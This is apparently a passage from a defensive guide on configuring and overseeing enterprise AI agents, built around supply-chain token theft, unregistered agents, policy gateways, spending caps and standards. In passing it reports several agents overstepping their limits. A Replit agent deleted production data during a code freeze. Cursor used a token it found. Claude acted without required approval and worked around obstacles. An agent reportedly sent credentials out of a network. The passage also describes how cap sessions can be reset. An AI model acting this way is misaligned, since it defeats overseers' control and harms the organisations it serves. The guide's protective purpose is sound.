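A supplier that connects to many clients usually holds a token for each of them, so one break-in at the supplier can expose them all. This happened in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Drift connected to clients' Salesforce databases through OAuth tokens. Cloudflare, for example, used Drift to let website visitors contact the company.

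According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud environment, and took the clients' tokens from there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce databases. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

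Drift's model played no part in the theft. The attacker used the tokens directly, so an approval step inside Drift, or a model that resisted every prompt injection, would not have prevented it. Larsen and colleagues add that the cause was not a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Still, the platform accepted the tokens, the supplier stored them, and the clients had agreed to the connection.

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed timeline of what happened on its side.

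| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database with the stolen credential |
| 17 August | The attacker exports the text of support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare widens its response into a full investigation |
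| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |

The export was too fast for anyone to interrupt, but the attacker had spent more than four days looking around first, so an alert on the first unusual login could have come in time. Salesloft probably could not have raised that alert, because the logins took place in Cloudflare's database. Cloudflare could have raised it, and now recommends that companies monitor outside connections for large exports and unfamiliar locations, though it acknowledges that such logs can be difficult to capture.

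Revoking the tokens on 20 August stopped the attacker from using them, but Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until three days later. The delay mattered because support cases can contain secrets that customers paste in while asking for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Its customers learned of the theft 16 days after it happened. Cloudflare took the blame, saying "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". This was reasonable, because many customers had probably never heard of Salesloft and could not have checked its security.

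Narrow access limited the damage in one part of the attack. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in Google Workspace, Google's office software. According to Larsen and colleagues, the tokens opened only the very small number of accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same companies. A client can't do much about a supplier's GitHub account, but it can limit what a stolen token gives access to.

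### Agents that nobody registered

Both Salesloft and its clients knew that Drift was connected. A client has far less control over an agent it doesn't know about, and surveys suggest that most enterprises have such agents.

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED report by Vittoria Elliott, published on 29 October 2026 and based on unnamed sources. According to WIRED, a contractor for the consultancy Accenture connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account, and the agent ran on a Defense Department network for two months. One source said the contractor had given the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This reportedly gave it administrative access and a way around the normal login controls. WIRED also reported that the agent appears to have sent login credentials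 and a map of the network to an outside website, which NIST has flagged as high risk.

Accenture denies wrongdoing and told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who investigated them. The Defense Department declined to discuss its networks with WIRED. Constantin notes that The Next Web, which published the summary, had not independently verified the report, so the public evidence consists of anonymous sources supporting the allegations and an unpublished investigation rejecting them.

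If the sources are right, the usual division of control did not apply. Neither Accenture nor the department would have chosen the agent's tools or approval steps, and the best record of what the agent had read would have been in one person's private account. The department could have disabled the login but not switched off the agent. The department's own logs might have shown only the contractor at work. The case would still be weak evidence about the agents Accenture installs officially, because it concerns one person's private subscription.

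WIRED's sources and Accenture also disagree about what happened afterwards. Federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and the sources said that Accenture did not initially report this one to the government. Whichever account is right, a reporting deadline depends on the contractor, which is often the first to know of an event and has to decide whether it counts as an incident. If the contractor decides that it doesn't, a client that relies on its report won't learn of the event.

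A client can remove a contractor, but usually only after the damage is done. *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an intrusion at the FBI that the bureau's cyber chief blamed on a contractor who had not applied an available fix. The case did not involve AI agents, but the consequences fell on the same parties: the contractor lost the work, and sensitive information about FBI employees may have been exposed.

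Employees can also connect agents on their own. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a break-in that had started at Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then decrypted customers' variables that were not marked as sensitive.

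Context.ai's account, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), emphasizes Vercel's role. It says Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's own settings seem to have allowed. The two accounts are compatible, since Context.ai failed to protect the token and Vercel's settings had let it carry broad permissions. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, who sees the same pattern in the Drift and Vercel break-ins with different vendors, points out that none of it required "a novel AI attack technique".

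Context.ai said it had alerted all affected customers, according to The Hacker News. When the customer is a single employee who signed up on their own, the notice may never reach the employer's security team, and the employer has no contract entitling it to notice.

A client can find many of these connections by listing the outside applications its staff have given access to. Vercel advises Google administrators to look for Context.ai's application this way. The list would not include an agent that uses somebody's login, as the Accenture contractor's reportedly did. The client can also require an administrator to approve each new connection, but if approval takes three weeks, people with deadlines will look for a way around it. Somebody therefore has to answer within a day or two, and the client should offer an approved agent that does most of what its staff want from their private ones.

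### Handover

Even an agent the client approved can become almost as unfamiliar once the project team leaves. Forrester observes that most enterprises keep decades of business logic in spreadsheets, exceptions and the memories of long-serving staff, and that an embedded engineer's real product is an encoded version of how the company makes decisions. At the manufacturer, a buyer might mention in a meeting that a steel invoice may exceed the order by 2%, and the engineer would encode that as a rule. If the integrator doesn't record who agreed to the rule and why, nobody will know a year later whether it is safe to change.

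The manufacturer has named an owner in the IT department and a sponsor in accounts payable, but being named in a register does not mean that a person can run the agent. Before the integrator leaves, the owner should be receiving the alerts and should have replaced a token, changed a limit, and switched the agent off and on again without help.

Revoking the integrator's access takes more than closing one account. The integrator may have created tokens under their own name, perhaps in a system that shows tokens only to their creator, as Railway's did with workspace tokens until November. If the manufacturer closes the integrator's account on the last day, the overnight payments may stop, so the manufacturer will be tempted to leave it open. It is safer to issue new tokens to the agent's own account first, then suspend the integrator's account while the integrator is still under contract. Anything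 that then stops working depended on the suspended account. A problem with the overnight run would show up the next morning, but one with a month-end report might take weeks to appear, so the suspension should include at least one month end.

The agent will keep changing even if nobody at the client touches it. Suppliers update their tools, the platform may change what a setting does, and the model's vendor may withdraw the model. A new model can behave differently in the same environment. In the Replit replication by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the production records, while other models often did. The client could keep a hundred old invoices for testing, including a few that are duplicates or have a changed account number, and run the agent on them before accepting a new model. The integrator should build this test set, because the vendor, rather than the client, may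 choose when the old model is withdrawn.

### Retirement

Retiring an agent is easy to neglect because an unused connection causes no trouble until someone steals its token. The Drift theft affected SpyCloud, a security company. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet SpyCloud still had a token to terminate when it learned of the theft. It does not say when it stopped being a customer. If it stopped before August 2025, the token remained in place after the contract ended, leaving the company exposed to risk from a product it no longer used.

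Deleting an agent does not disable its token, which works until it expires or somebody revokes it in the system that accepts it. Vercel similarly advises customers to replace stored secrets before deleting a project or even their whole account, because deletion does not remove the risk. If the manufacturer deletes its accounts-payable agent but forgets to revoke the payment token, the token can still be used to create payments, without the program that asked a clerk for approval.

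Cloudflare's response to the theft gives an idea of the work a full removal involves. It disabled Drift's user account, revoked the application's identifier and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new secrets. A client that keeps a list of each agent's tokens, accounts and installed software could do the same calmly on the day a contract ends. But it should keep the logs, because it may discover a wrong payment months after the agent has gone.

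An agent's sponsor is responsible for deciding when to retire it, but a sponsor who has moved to another job won't be thinking about an old agent. The agent's access should therefore expire every six months unless the sponsor renews it.

### What each side gains

Integrators who leave a token's permissions too broad are often responding sensibly to the way clients pay, since few clients ask to see an agent being refused access. Forrester reports that AWS describes a method that allows 45 hours for a prototype and measures the result by business outcomes rather than billable hours. Forrester argues that a provider paid by outcome takes on integration risk that its customers have always carried.

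Paying an integrator by outcome shifts the risk that the agent doesn't work to the integrator, but the client keeps the risk that the agent works and does harm, unless the agreed outcome includes the harm. Suppose a manufacturer pays its integrator €1 for each invoice that the agent pays without involving a person. At 200 invoices a day and 250 working days a year, the fee could reach €50,000 a year. A rule that sends the 30 most doubtful invoices to a clerk every day would reduce that fee by €7,500, which gives the integrator a reason to oppose it. If the contract also deducted wrong payments from the fee, preventing a single wrong payment of €8,400 would make the rule worthwhile for the integrator. Even then, six such payments would use up the whole fee, and the manufacturer would bear any further losses.

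Forrester thinks that platform vendors use embedded engineers partly to make their products harder to leave, as data, workflows and governance accumulate around them. Retiring an agent can then be expensive for the client, as well as easy to forget. Integrators also reuse their work. Under a partnership with Anthropic, engineers at Tata Consultancy Services are to contribute reusable components for Claude Code, starting with insurance claims and lending advice. A component that many clients use will probably get more testing than one written in a hurry for a single client, but a mistake in its permissions would reach every client that installs it.

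Clients bear some responsibility. The manager who ordered the agent may have promised savings by the end of the quarter, and may press the integrator to skip the permission review. Hiring a consultancy also gives the manager someone to blame if a supplier isn't paid, but this doesn't help the supplier.

Doing all the work in-house would remove some of these conflicts, and Forrester expects companies to move in that direction. Its main example is Uber, which sent 30 of its own engineers to sit with finance, legal and HR staff for two weeks at a time. The time needed for one financial report fell from two days to ten minutes, but the figures don't cover what access the agents received or how often they were wrong. Forrester also concedes that almost no enterprise can staff this work itself today. An integrator who has connected twenty payment agents has probably seen a forged account number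 before, while the manufacturer's IT department may not have. For most clients, the realistic choice is to hire an experienced integrator but employ at least one person who can read the configuration and is free to object to it.

### What a contract can settle

Consultancy contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how often they deal with any of this. The cases above suggest some terms that a client could ask for:

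- The integrator lists every account and token it creates, with its scope and expiry date, and keeps the list current.
- Nobody connects a personal agent, or an agent the client has not registered, to the client's systems.
- A supplier that revokes tokens because of a suspected theft tells the affected clients the same day. Cloudflare waited three days.
- The contract names who tests the agent when the model or a tool changes, and who pays for the test.
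- When the contract ends, the client revokes all access itself, and the integrator helps to find what depends on it.

Contracts can move the cost of a wrong payment from one company to another, but they cannot make leaked data secret again. A contractor with a deadline can also break a contractual ban on personal agents, much as Replit's agent broke the code freeze, so the client still needs a way to detect violations. Payment terms may have more effect than prohibitions. For example, the manufacturer could hold back the last fifth of the fee until the agent has kept running through a month end with the integrator's account suspended.

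## Default settings and limits enforced outside the model

Even a careful contract leaves many settings unmentioned. If the integrator doesn't change them, the platform's defaults determine whose access the agent uses, which tools it can call, when it has to ask a person and what the log shows.

### What platforms do when nobody changes a setting

The table lists documented defaults from 2026. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and the client can attach a policy to the gateway, with rules that determine which calls are allowed. In Copilot Studio, the "maker" is the person who builds the agent.

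| Setting | Platform | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Copilot Studio | The end user's for most tools, the maker's for some |
| Access | ServiceNow | That of whoever starts the agent |
| Access | Agentforce | A dedicated user for customer-service agents, the logged-in user for employees' assistants |
| Tools | AgentCore without a policy | Every tool on the gateway |
| Tools | AgentCore with a policy | None until a rule permits it |
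| Approval | Copilot Studio | Only for tools where the maker requires it |
| Approval | Agentforce | Before e-mail actions |
| Approval | Claude Code | A model reviews the riskier actions |
| Approval | Codex | A person answers the permission requests |
| Log | Copilot Studio | Changes to agents and a record of each conversation, without its text |
| Log | AgentCore | Only metrics for the gateway and the tools |

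Running an agent with its maker's access is the riskiest entry in the first group. Microsoft (2026) lists it among ten common misconfigurations because everyone who uses such an agent can reach whatever its maker can. Makers often choose their own credentials for testing, or keep them because they are the tool's default, and then publish the agent unchanged. Microsoft allows agents to use either the maker's or the user's credentials unless an administrator blocks the maker's.

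According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent by default takes on the roles of the user who starts it. This is safer when a clerk asks a question, but access lists only control who may start the agent, not what it does afterwards. This is how the agents in AppOmni's test came to act with an administrator's rights. Running the agent as a dedicated user avoids that problem if that user has few permissions. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* describes a command that creates such a user with a standard profile, three permission sets and no password, so nobody can log in as the agent. An administrator can then add more permissions.

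By default, agents on AgentCore can call any tool available through the gateway, according to Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway*. Once the client attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. An integrator who doesn't know that policies exist will therefore leave agents with unrestricted access to those tools.

Approval defaults are changing quickly. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry with a September release date, describes a setting for each tool that makes the agent wait for a person's approval regardless of its instructions, but the maker has to turn it on. Another Copilot Studio default matters almost as much for payments. When an agent calls a workflow as a tool, an AI model fills in the inputs unless the maker sets a fixed value, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio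 workflows as tools to agents*. In a payment workflow, those inputs could include the account number.

The name of a setting can also mislead. Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot in May and June 2026 with a permission set to "Needs approval". Claude sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an e-mail draft, and said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. An integrator should therefore try an action that ought to need approval and see whether the agent stops.

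The logs lack detail that an investigator would need. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics for the gateway and its tools, and customers must complete a one-time setup before they can view traces. Copilot Studio's audit log holds a reference to each conversation, and Microsoft stores the text separately. An administrator can set that text's retention period to zero days, and some channels are not logged. Neither platform's defaults would give the manufacturer the full record it needed to explain the €8,400 payment.

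### How much defaults matter

Cloud storage offers a precedent. AWS had long kept new storage buckets private unless the customer opened them, and customers kept opening them by mistake. In April 2023, it began turning on an additional block against public access for every new bucket, but left existing buckets unchanged. A customer who wants a new bucket to be public now has to remove the block first. AWS evidently thought that one private setting was too easy to undo, but we can't tell from the change alone how many leaks it prevented.

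For agents, the evidence is suggestive at best. Many of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no authentication, which the protocol leaves optional, but the owners of demonstration servers might have left them open under any default. Microsoft's observation about maker credentials is more direct. Microsoft names the default of certain tools as one reason published agents run with too much access, but gives no numbers. Nobody seems to have changed the default for one group of integrators and compared its results with another group's.

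The comparison with storage is also limited, because "private" suits nearly every bucket while no single setting suits nearly every agent. The few customers who want a public bucket usually know it. If an administrator blocks maker credentials in Copilot Studio, every tool call needs a signed-in user, and Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents will fail. The change applies at once to all existing agents in that environment. The block suits an assistant that answers a clerk's questions, but it would stop the manufacturer's overnight run. According to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio, Microsoft left the block off by default. The risk to unattended agents may be why. A better default for these agents would be their own account with no permissions at first, so that the integrator has to add each one.

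### A policy check, step by step

A policy check decides whether a proposed call may run, and it does so in ordinary software that the model cannot change. AWS has offered one for AgentCore since March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the design, which treats the model as untrusted. For the bracket invoice it would work like this:

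1. The agent's program asks the gateway for a list of tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always refuse, so the model never learns that it exists.
2. The model proposes a payment of €8,400 to the bracket supplier, account ending 0417. The program sends the proposal to the gateway with the agent's token.
3. The policy engine compares the call with the rules. It takes the caller's identity from the token, which the model cannot alter, and the amount and account from the model's proposal.
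4. If the rules allow the call, the gateway passes it to the payment system. If not, the agent gets an error message and the payment system receives nothing.

The rules are of two types, "permit" and "forbid". For a request r, the decision is

allow(r) = (at least one permit rule matches r) and (no forbid rule matches r)

If there are no rules, every request is denied. The order of the rules doesn't affect the answer, and the same request always gets the same answer.

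If the manufacturer permits payments up to €10,000, the bracket payment passes even though the account number came from a forged invoice, because nothing in the request shows that the number is wrong. To stop the payment, a rule has to take into account what happened earlier in the run. Cedar, the language in which AWS customers write these rules, cannot do that because it evaluates each request separately. In August 2026, AWS released an extension, Dogwood, whose rules can also refer to the agent's earlier calls and their results (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

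AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes an example rule that closely fits the manufacturer's case. It allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned in the same session within the past hour. The purchase order gave an account ending 2291, so this rule would have blocked the payment to the account ending 0417, regardless of what was on the forged invoice. The manufacturer's version should also require the supplier in the lookup to match the supplier being paid. Otherwise, an agent that had looked up two suppliers could pay one supplier's bill into the other's account.

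The finance manager could instead write "pay only the account on the purchase order" in the agent's prompt. The model would probably follow that most of the time. But a forged invoice can come with a plausible letter about a change of bank, which the model has to weigh against the instruction. The policy engine avoids this problem because it does not process the letter. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, checks at the tool let through a much smaller share of harm than instructions did, though the two were tested on different incidents.

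A prompt can include instructions that a policy can't, such as "hold any invoice that looks odd". No one can write that as a precise condition, but a model that flags a strange letterhead may catch a fraud that every rule would miss. The manufacturer should use both, and rely on the policy for any condition that can be written precisely.

People also make mistakes when writing rules. AWS lets customers describe a rule in plain language, has a model translate it into Cedar, and then checks the result mathematically for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict one another. The same analysis can show the effect of an edit. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the product is a limited edition, and an edit then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule denied.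 The analysis reports the new rule as more permissive, although the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis can't detect that a rule differs from what the client meant, so a ceiling of €100,000 typed in place of €10,000 would pass every check.

The check also covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the agent finds a token that works directly on the payment system, as Cursor found one for Railway, calls made with that token bypass the rules. The payment system should therefore accept agent payments only from the gateway. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that even inside the gateway, policies apply only to tools, while "resources", which MCP servers use to offer data for reading, always get through. An integrator who moves supplier records from a tool to a resource would remove them from the policy's control without editing any rule.

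A policy can also run in log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided without blocking anything. This is useful for finding rules that are too strict, but somebody has to switch the policy to enforcement afterwards. Until then, a client may think the policy is limiting the agent when it is only logging decisions.

### Spending caps

An agent limited to €10,000 per payment can still make a hundred payments of €9,000, so the client also needs to cap the total paid over a period.

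Such caps are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes one mistake that AWS itself pointed out. Suppose the cap is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check because none has finished, so all three go through, moving $6,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, which takes a one-word change, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and it blocks the third.

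A limit can also fail because of the period it covers. In AgentCore, the sum covers one session, and the agent's program chooses the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset the sum by starting a new session, and AWS warns that such limits don't protect against a determined caller. The manufacturer could reset the sum by accident. Its agent starts a new run for every e-mail, and if the program gives each run its own session, a cap meant for the whole day would apply to each invoice separately and never be reached. The daily cap belongs in the payment system, which handles every payment regardless of session.

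The same applies to approval by two people. A Dogwood rule can require two approval events before a payment, but it only counts the events and doesn't check whether they came from different people. AWS's mathematical analysis also doesn't work on history-aware rules. An integrator is better off keeping the simple ceilings in ordinary Cedar and using Dogwood only where the order of events matters.

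AWS also has a separate payment feature for agents. A payment session can have a budget, and further payments fail once the agent reaches it. But the budget is optional, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*, so an integrator in a hurry may leave it out.

### Production, deletion and backups

Some limits do not require anyone to foresee what an agent will try. If test and production systems have separate accounts, and no credential works in both, an agent that misunderstands its task in the test system can damage only test data. Replit introduced that separation after its agent deleted Lemkin's database. The accounts-payable agent's test payment system should have no connection to the bank, so that a wrong setting can't cause a real payment.

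Railway's 48-hour delay similarly gives the customer time to undo a deletion, whatever led to it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway can also collect changes and show them to the user before they take effect, and it can hide a production environment's settings and logs from ordinary team members. Its Guardrails feature lets administrators forbid certain actions throughout a workspace. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Guardrails offered two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet. Neither would have stopped an agent from deleting a volume, so a client should check which actions a feature with such a name covers.

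Backups help only if the agent's credentials cannot delete or overwrite them. The simplest arrangement is to have a separate account copy data out of production, and to give no agent, and preferably no integrator, credentials for that account. Someone should restore a copy every few months so that the client knows how old its newest usable backup is before an emergency, which Crane did not. An untested backup may also lack something the application needs.

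Backups won't bring back money, however. For the manufacturer, the closest equivalent to a deletion delay is the wait for the evening bank run.

### A starting configuration for the accounts-payable agent

The table combines these limits with those from earlier sections. The amounts are invented. The clerk's share follows the earlier rule, under which about 170 of the 200 daily invoices are paid automatically and 30 go to a person.

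| Setting | Starting value | Work it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Only mail from addresses in the supplier register starts a run | A new supplier's first invoice waits for a person |
| Account | The agent's own, with a named sponsor and IT owner; access ends after six months unless the sponsor renews it | Two renewals a year |
| Token | One hour; read one mailbox, read purchase orders, create payments | Any new task needs a new permission |
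| Tools | Three, with pinned versions; the order lookup returns only the current supplier's orders | Updates wait for a review |
| Outgoing mail | None | The clerk answers questions about payment dates |
| Destination | The supplier and account must match the purchase order from the same run | Suppliers who change banks wait for a phone call |
| Duplicates | The payment system refuses a second payment for the same invoice | Corrected invoices need a person |
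| Single payment | At most €10,000; a person enters larger ones | Large orders |
| Daily total | At most €150,000 without a person's approval, counted by the payment system | Busy days at the end of the month |
| Approval | A clerk sees the exact supplier, amount and account for about 30 payments a day | Those 30 payments, by up to a few hours |
| Release | One bank run at 18:00; the clerk and the IT owner can cancel payments and disable the agent | Urgent payments |
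| Log | The full record described earlier, with no sampling, in a store the agent cannot edit | Almost nothing |
| Test system | Separate accounts and no connection to the bank | Someone has to keep the test data realistic |
| Backups | Daily copies of supplier and payment records, under an account the agent cannot use | A restore test every few months |

If the 170 automatic payments average €600, they total €102,000 on a normal day, so a daily cap of €150,000 leaves room for a total almost 50% above that. The cap also limits what the manufacturer could lose to unreviewed payments in one day to €150,000. Without it, a faulty agent could create any number of payments under €2,000, and each would pass the other rules if it matched an order. A loss of €150,000 is still large, and a company with steadier invoices could set the cap closer to its normal total.

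The destination rule probably causes the most annoyance. Suppose 40 suppliers a year change banks, and someone spends 20 minutes confirming each change by calling a number already on file. That takes a little over 13 hours a year, which seems reasonable compared with losing one payment of €8,400. But suppliers will be paid late if the person who makes the calls is on holiday, so the manufacturer needs a deputy for that job.

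For the first month, the agent should work only in the test system, on copies of real invoices, while the clerk pays the originals as before. The policy can run in log-only mode because no money is at stake. If the policy would have refused a payment that the clerk made, either the rule is too strict or the clerk made a mistake. The manufacturer gives up a month of savings, and an integrator who has promised quick results may object.

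### Why such limits fail, and whether they will last

People turn off strict settings, as many Claude Code users do with permission checks. If a limit interrupts a manager's month-end work and the manager can remove it, they soon will. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a support employee builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database and turns off the sign-in requirement because only colleagues will use the agent. The product requires sign-in by default and warns anyone who turns it off, but a warning doesn't stop someone who thinks the risk is small.

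It helps if a person in a hurry can't remove a limit alone. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep rules outside the agent's code, where security and compliance teams can manage them. In Copilot Studio, a setting for a group of environments overrides the settings of the individual environments. Exceptions should also expire automatically. If the finance manager could lift the daily cap only until midnight, it would be back the next morning without anyone having to remember to restore it. But if a default blocks the agent's ordinary work, the integrator will remove it on the first day and may well replace it with a single rule that permits everything. AWS's analysis can flag such a rule, but a strict default is much more likely to last if it still allows ordinary tasks.

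Rules can also miss actions that their author didn't anticipate. A policy that refuses everything not explicitly permitted can block such actions, but it doesn't prevent a permitted action from having an unexpected effect, such as paying a matched invoice for goods that never arrived. It also works badly for an agent with a command line or a browser, where one permitted tool can do thousands of different things.

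Researchers have not solved that problem. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and checked whether each required little effort from the user, defined its rules formally, and enforced them without depending on a model's judgement. No system fully met all of these criteria, and none had enforcement code that had been proved correct. For an open-ended agent, integrators therefore have to rely more on separate environments, delays and backups, which limit the damage from actions the rules don't cover. The accounts-payable agent is among the easiest to write rules for because it has three tools and one regular task.

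Default settings and limits outside the model will still be needed as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, as the newer model in the study by Wang and colleagues did. At 200 payments a day and 250 working days, the manufacturer makes 50,000 payments a year. A model that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong would cause 50 wrong payments, and one that gets one in 10,000 wrong would cause five. The ceiling determines how large those five can be, however accurate the model is. A better model also would not have prevented the Salesloft theft.

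More capable agents may also be better at getting around obstacles, as Claude did with link-shortening services. A limit the payment system enforces is harder to get around than one the agent only reads about.

Some of the limits should loosen as evidence builds up. After half a year the agent will have made about 21,250 automatic payments. If careful checks found no wrong payments among them, and errors are independent, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 3/21,250, or about one in 7,000. That would be a fair reason to raise the €2,000 threshold a little, but not to €10,000, because larger payments attract more determined fraud and the agent's record doesn't include any. The ban on changing bank details can stay however good the model becomes, since the agent never needs to change them.

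## Standards, legal duties and audits

Nobody requires the manufacturer to configure its accounts-payable agent this carefully. As of December 2026, the standards on agents' permissions, approvals and logs are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 and probably won't cover an agent that pays invoices. To find out whether the agent's limits work, the manufacturer has to test them itself or hire someone to do it.

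### What the main instruments require

Six instruments deal fairly directly with the settings an integrator chooses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. OWASP, a software security non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws, added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also sells insurance for them. The sixth is the AI Act.

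| Instrument | Permissions | Approval | Logs | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Only the access the task needs; a strict list of allowed network destinations where possible | No separate practice | Collect, keep and analyse evidence | No |
| Singapore's framework | Limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment | A person approves at significant checkpoints | Monitor agents in use | No |
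| OWASP Top 10 | No more autonomy or access than the task needs | Confirmation of high-impact actions | Record the agent's actions and tool calls | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's own rules | The company's own rules | Event logs at least while the system is in use | No, but certification is available |
| AIUC-1 | Limits on system access and unsafe tool calls | Human review of high-risk outputs | Record the agent's activity | No, but certification is available |
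| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No rule on token scopes | Effective oversight by competent people | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

These instruments mostly set goals, which an integrator still has to turn into specific settings. The AI Act, for example, requires competent overseers but does not limit how many requests one clerk may review in a day. Singapore's framework at least addresses approval fatigue. It warns that people over-trust a system that has worked well, and recommends regular checks on whether their oversight is still effective. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is also voluntary, but stricter about which tasks to give an agent.

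A certificate may cover less than customers assume. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. A certified company could still have an agent whose account token is in a stray file. AIUC-1 is closer to what the manufacturer needs because it includes technical tests of the agent. But the certificate usually belongs to the vendor of a finished agent, who can't test a token that the manufacturer's integrator creates later.

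The US practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". Some would suit any client. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend designing security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, testing those controls before use, and working with independent external auditors. Their definition of a "control incident" is less suitable for a client's own statistics, because it includes an unauthorised financial transaction only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to make it. A payment would not count if the agent made it by following instructions hidden in a supplier's e-mail. The manufacturer should count unauthorised payments whether or not an attacker directed them.

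### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It has since produced drafts and blog posts, but apparently no finished standard for agents.

The work on identity has attracted the most interest. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series, followed on 27 October. Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. If suppliers began sending their own agents to chase payments, the project would give the manufacturer little help.

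NIST's August post on agent identity describes two existing techniques that could help with problems from earlier sections. Most tokens, like the one Cursor found at PocketOS, work for anyone who presents them. A sender-constrained token also requires a secret key held by the program it was issued to, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. However, an agent that can read the whole computer might find the key too. The other technique, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request a specific permission instead of a general one. The accounts-payable agent could request permission to pay €8,400 to the account ending 2291, instead of the usual permission to create payments. This would bring the token's permissions much closer to what the task needs, which is the part of the overlap rule that integrators find hardest to enforce. The payment system would have to support these requests.

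On security controls, NIST is further behind. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for US federal systems, and an "overlay" selects and adapts them for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, the only one with a published outline was for fine-tuning and using predictive AI. (The title does not refer to some new kind of machine. An executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

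On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced its final guidelines on protecting tokens. They are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). They are not specific to agents, but an agent's token needs the same protection as any other. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against those attacks, open for comment until 18 December.

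None of this binds private companies, but NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A company that sells to the US government may therefore first encounter them as contract terms.

### When the EU AI Act reaches an enterprise agent

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

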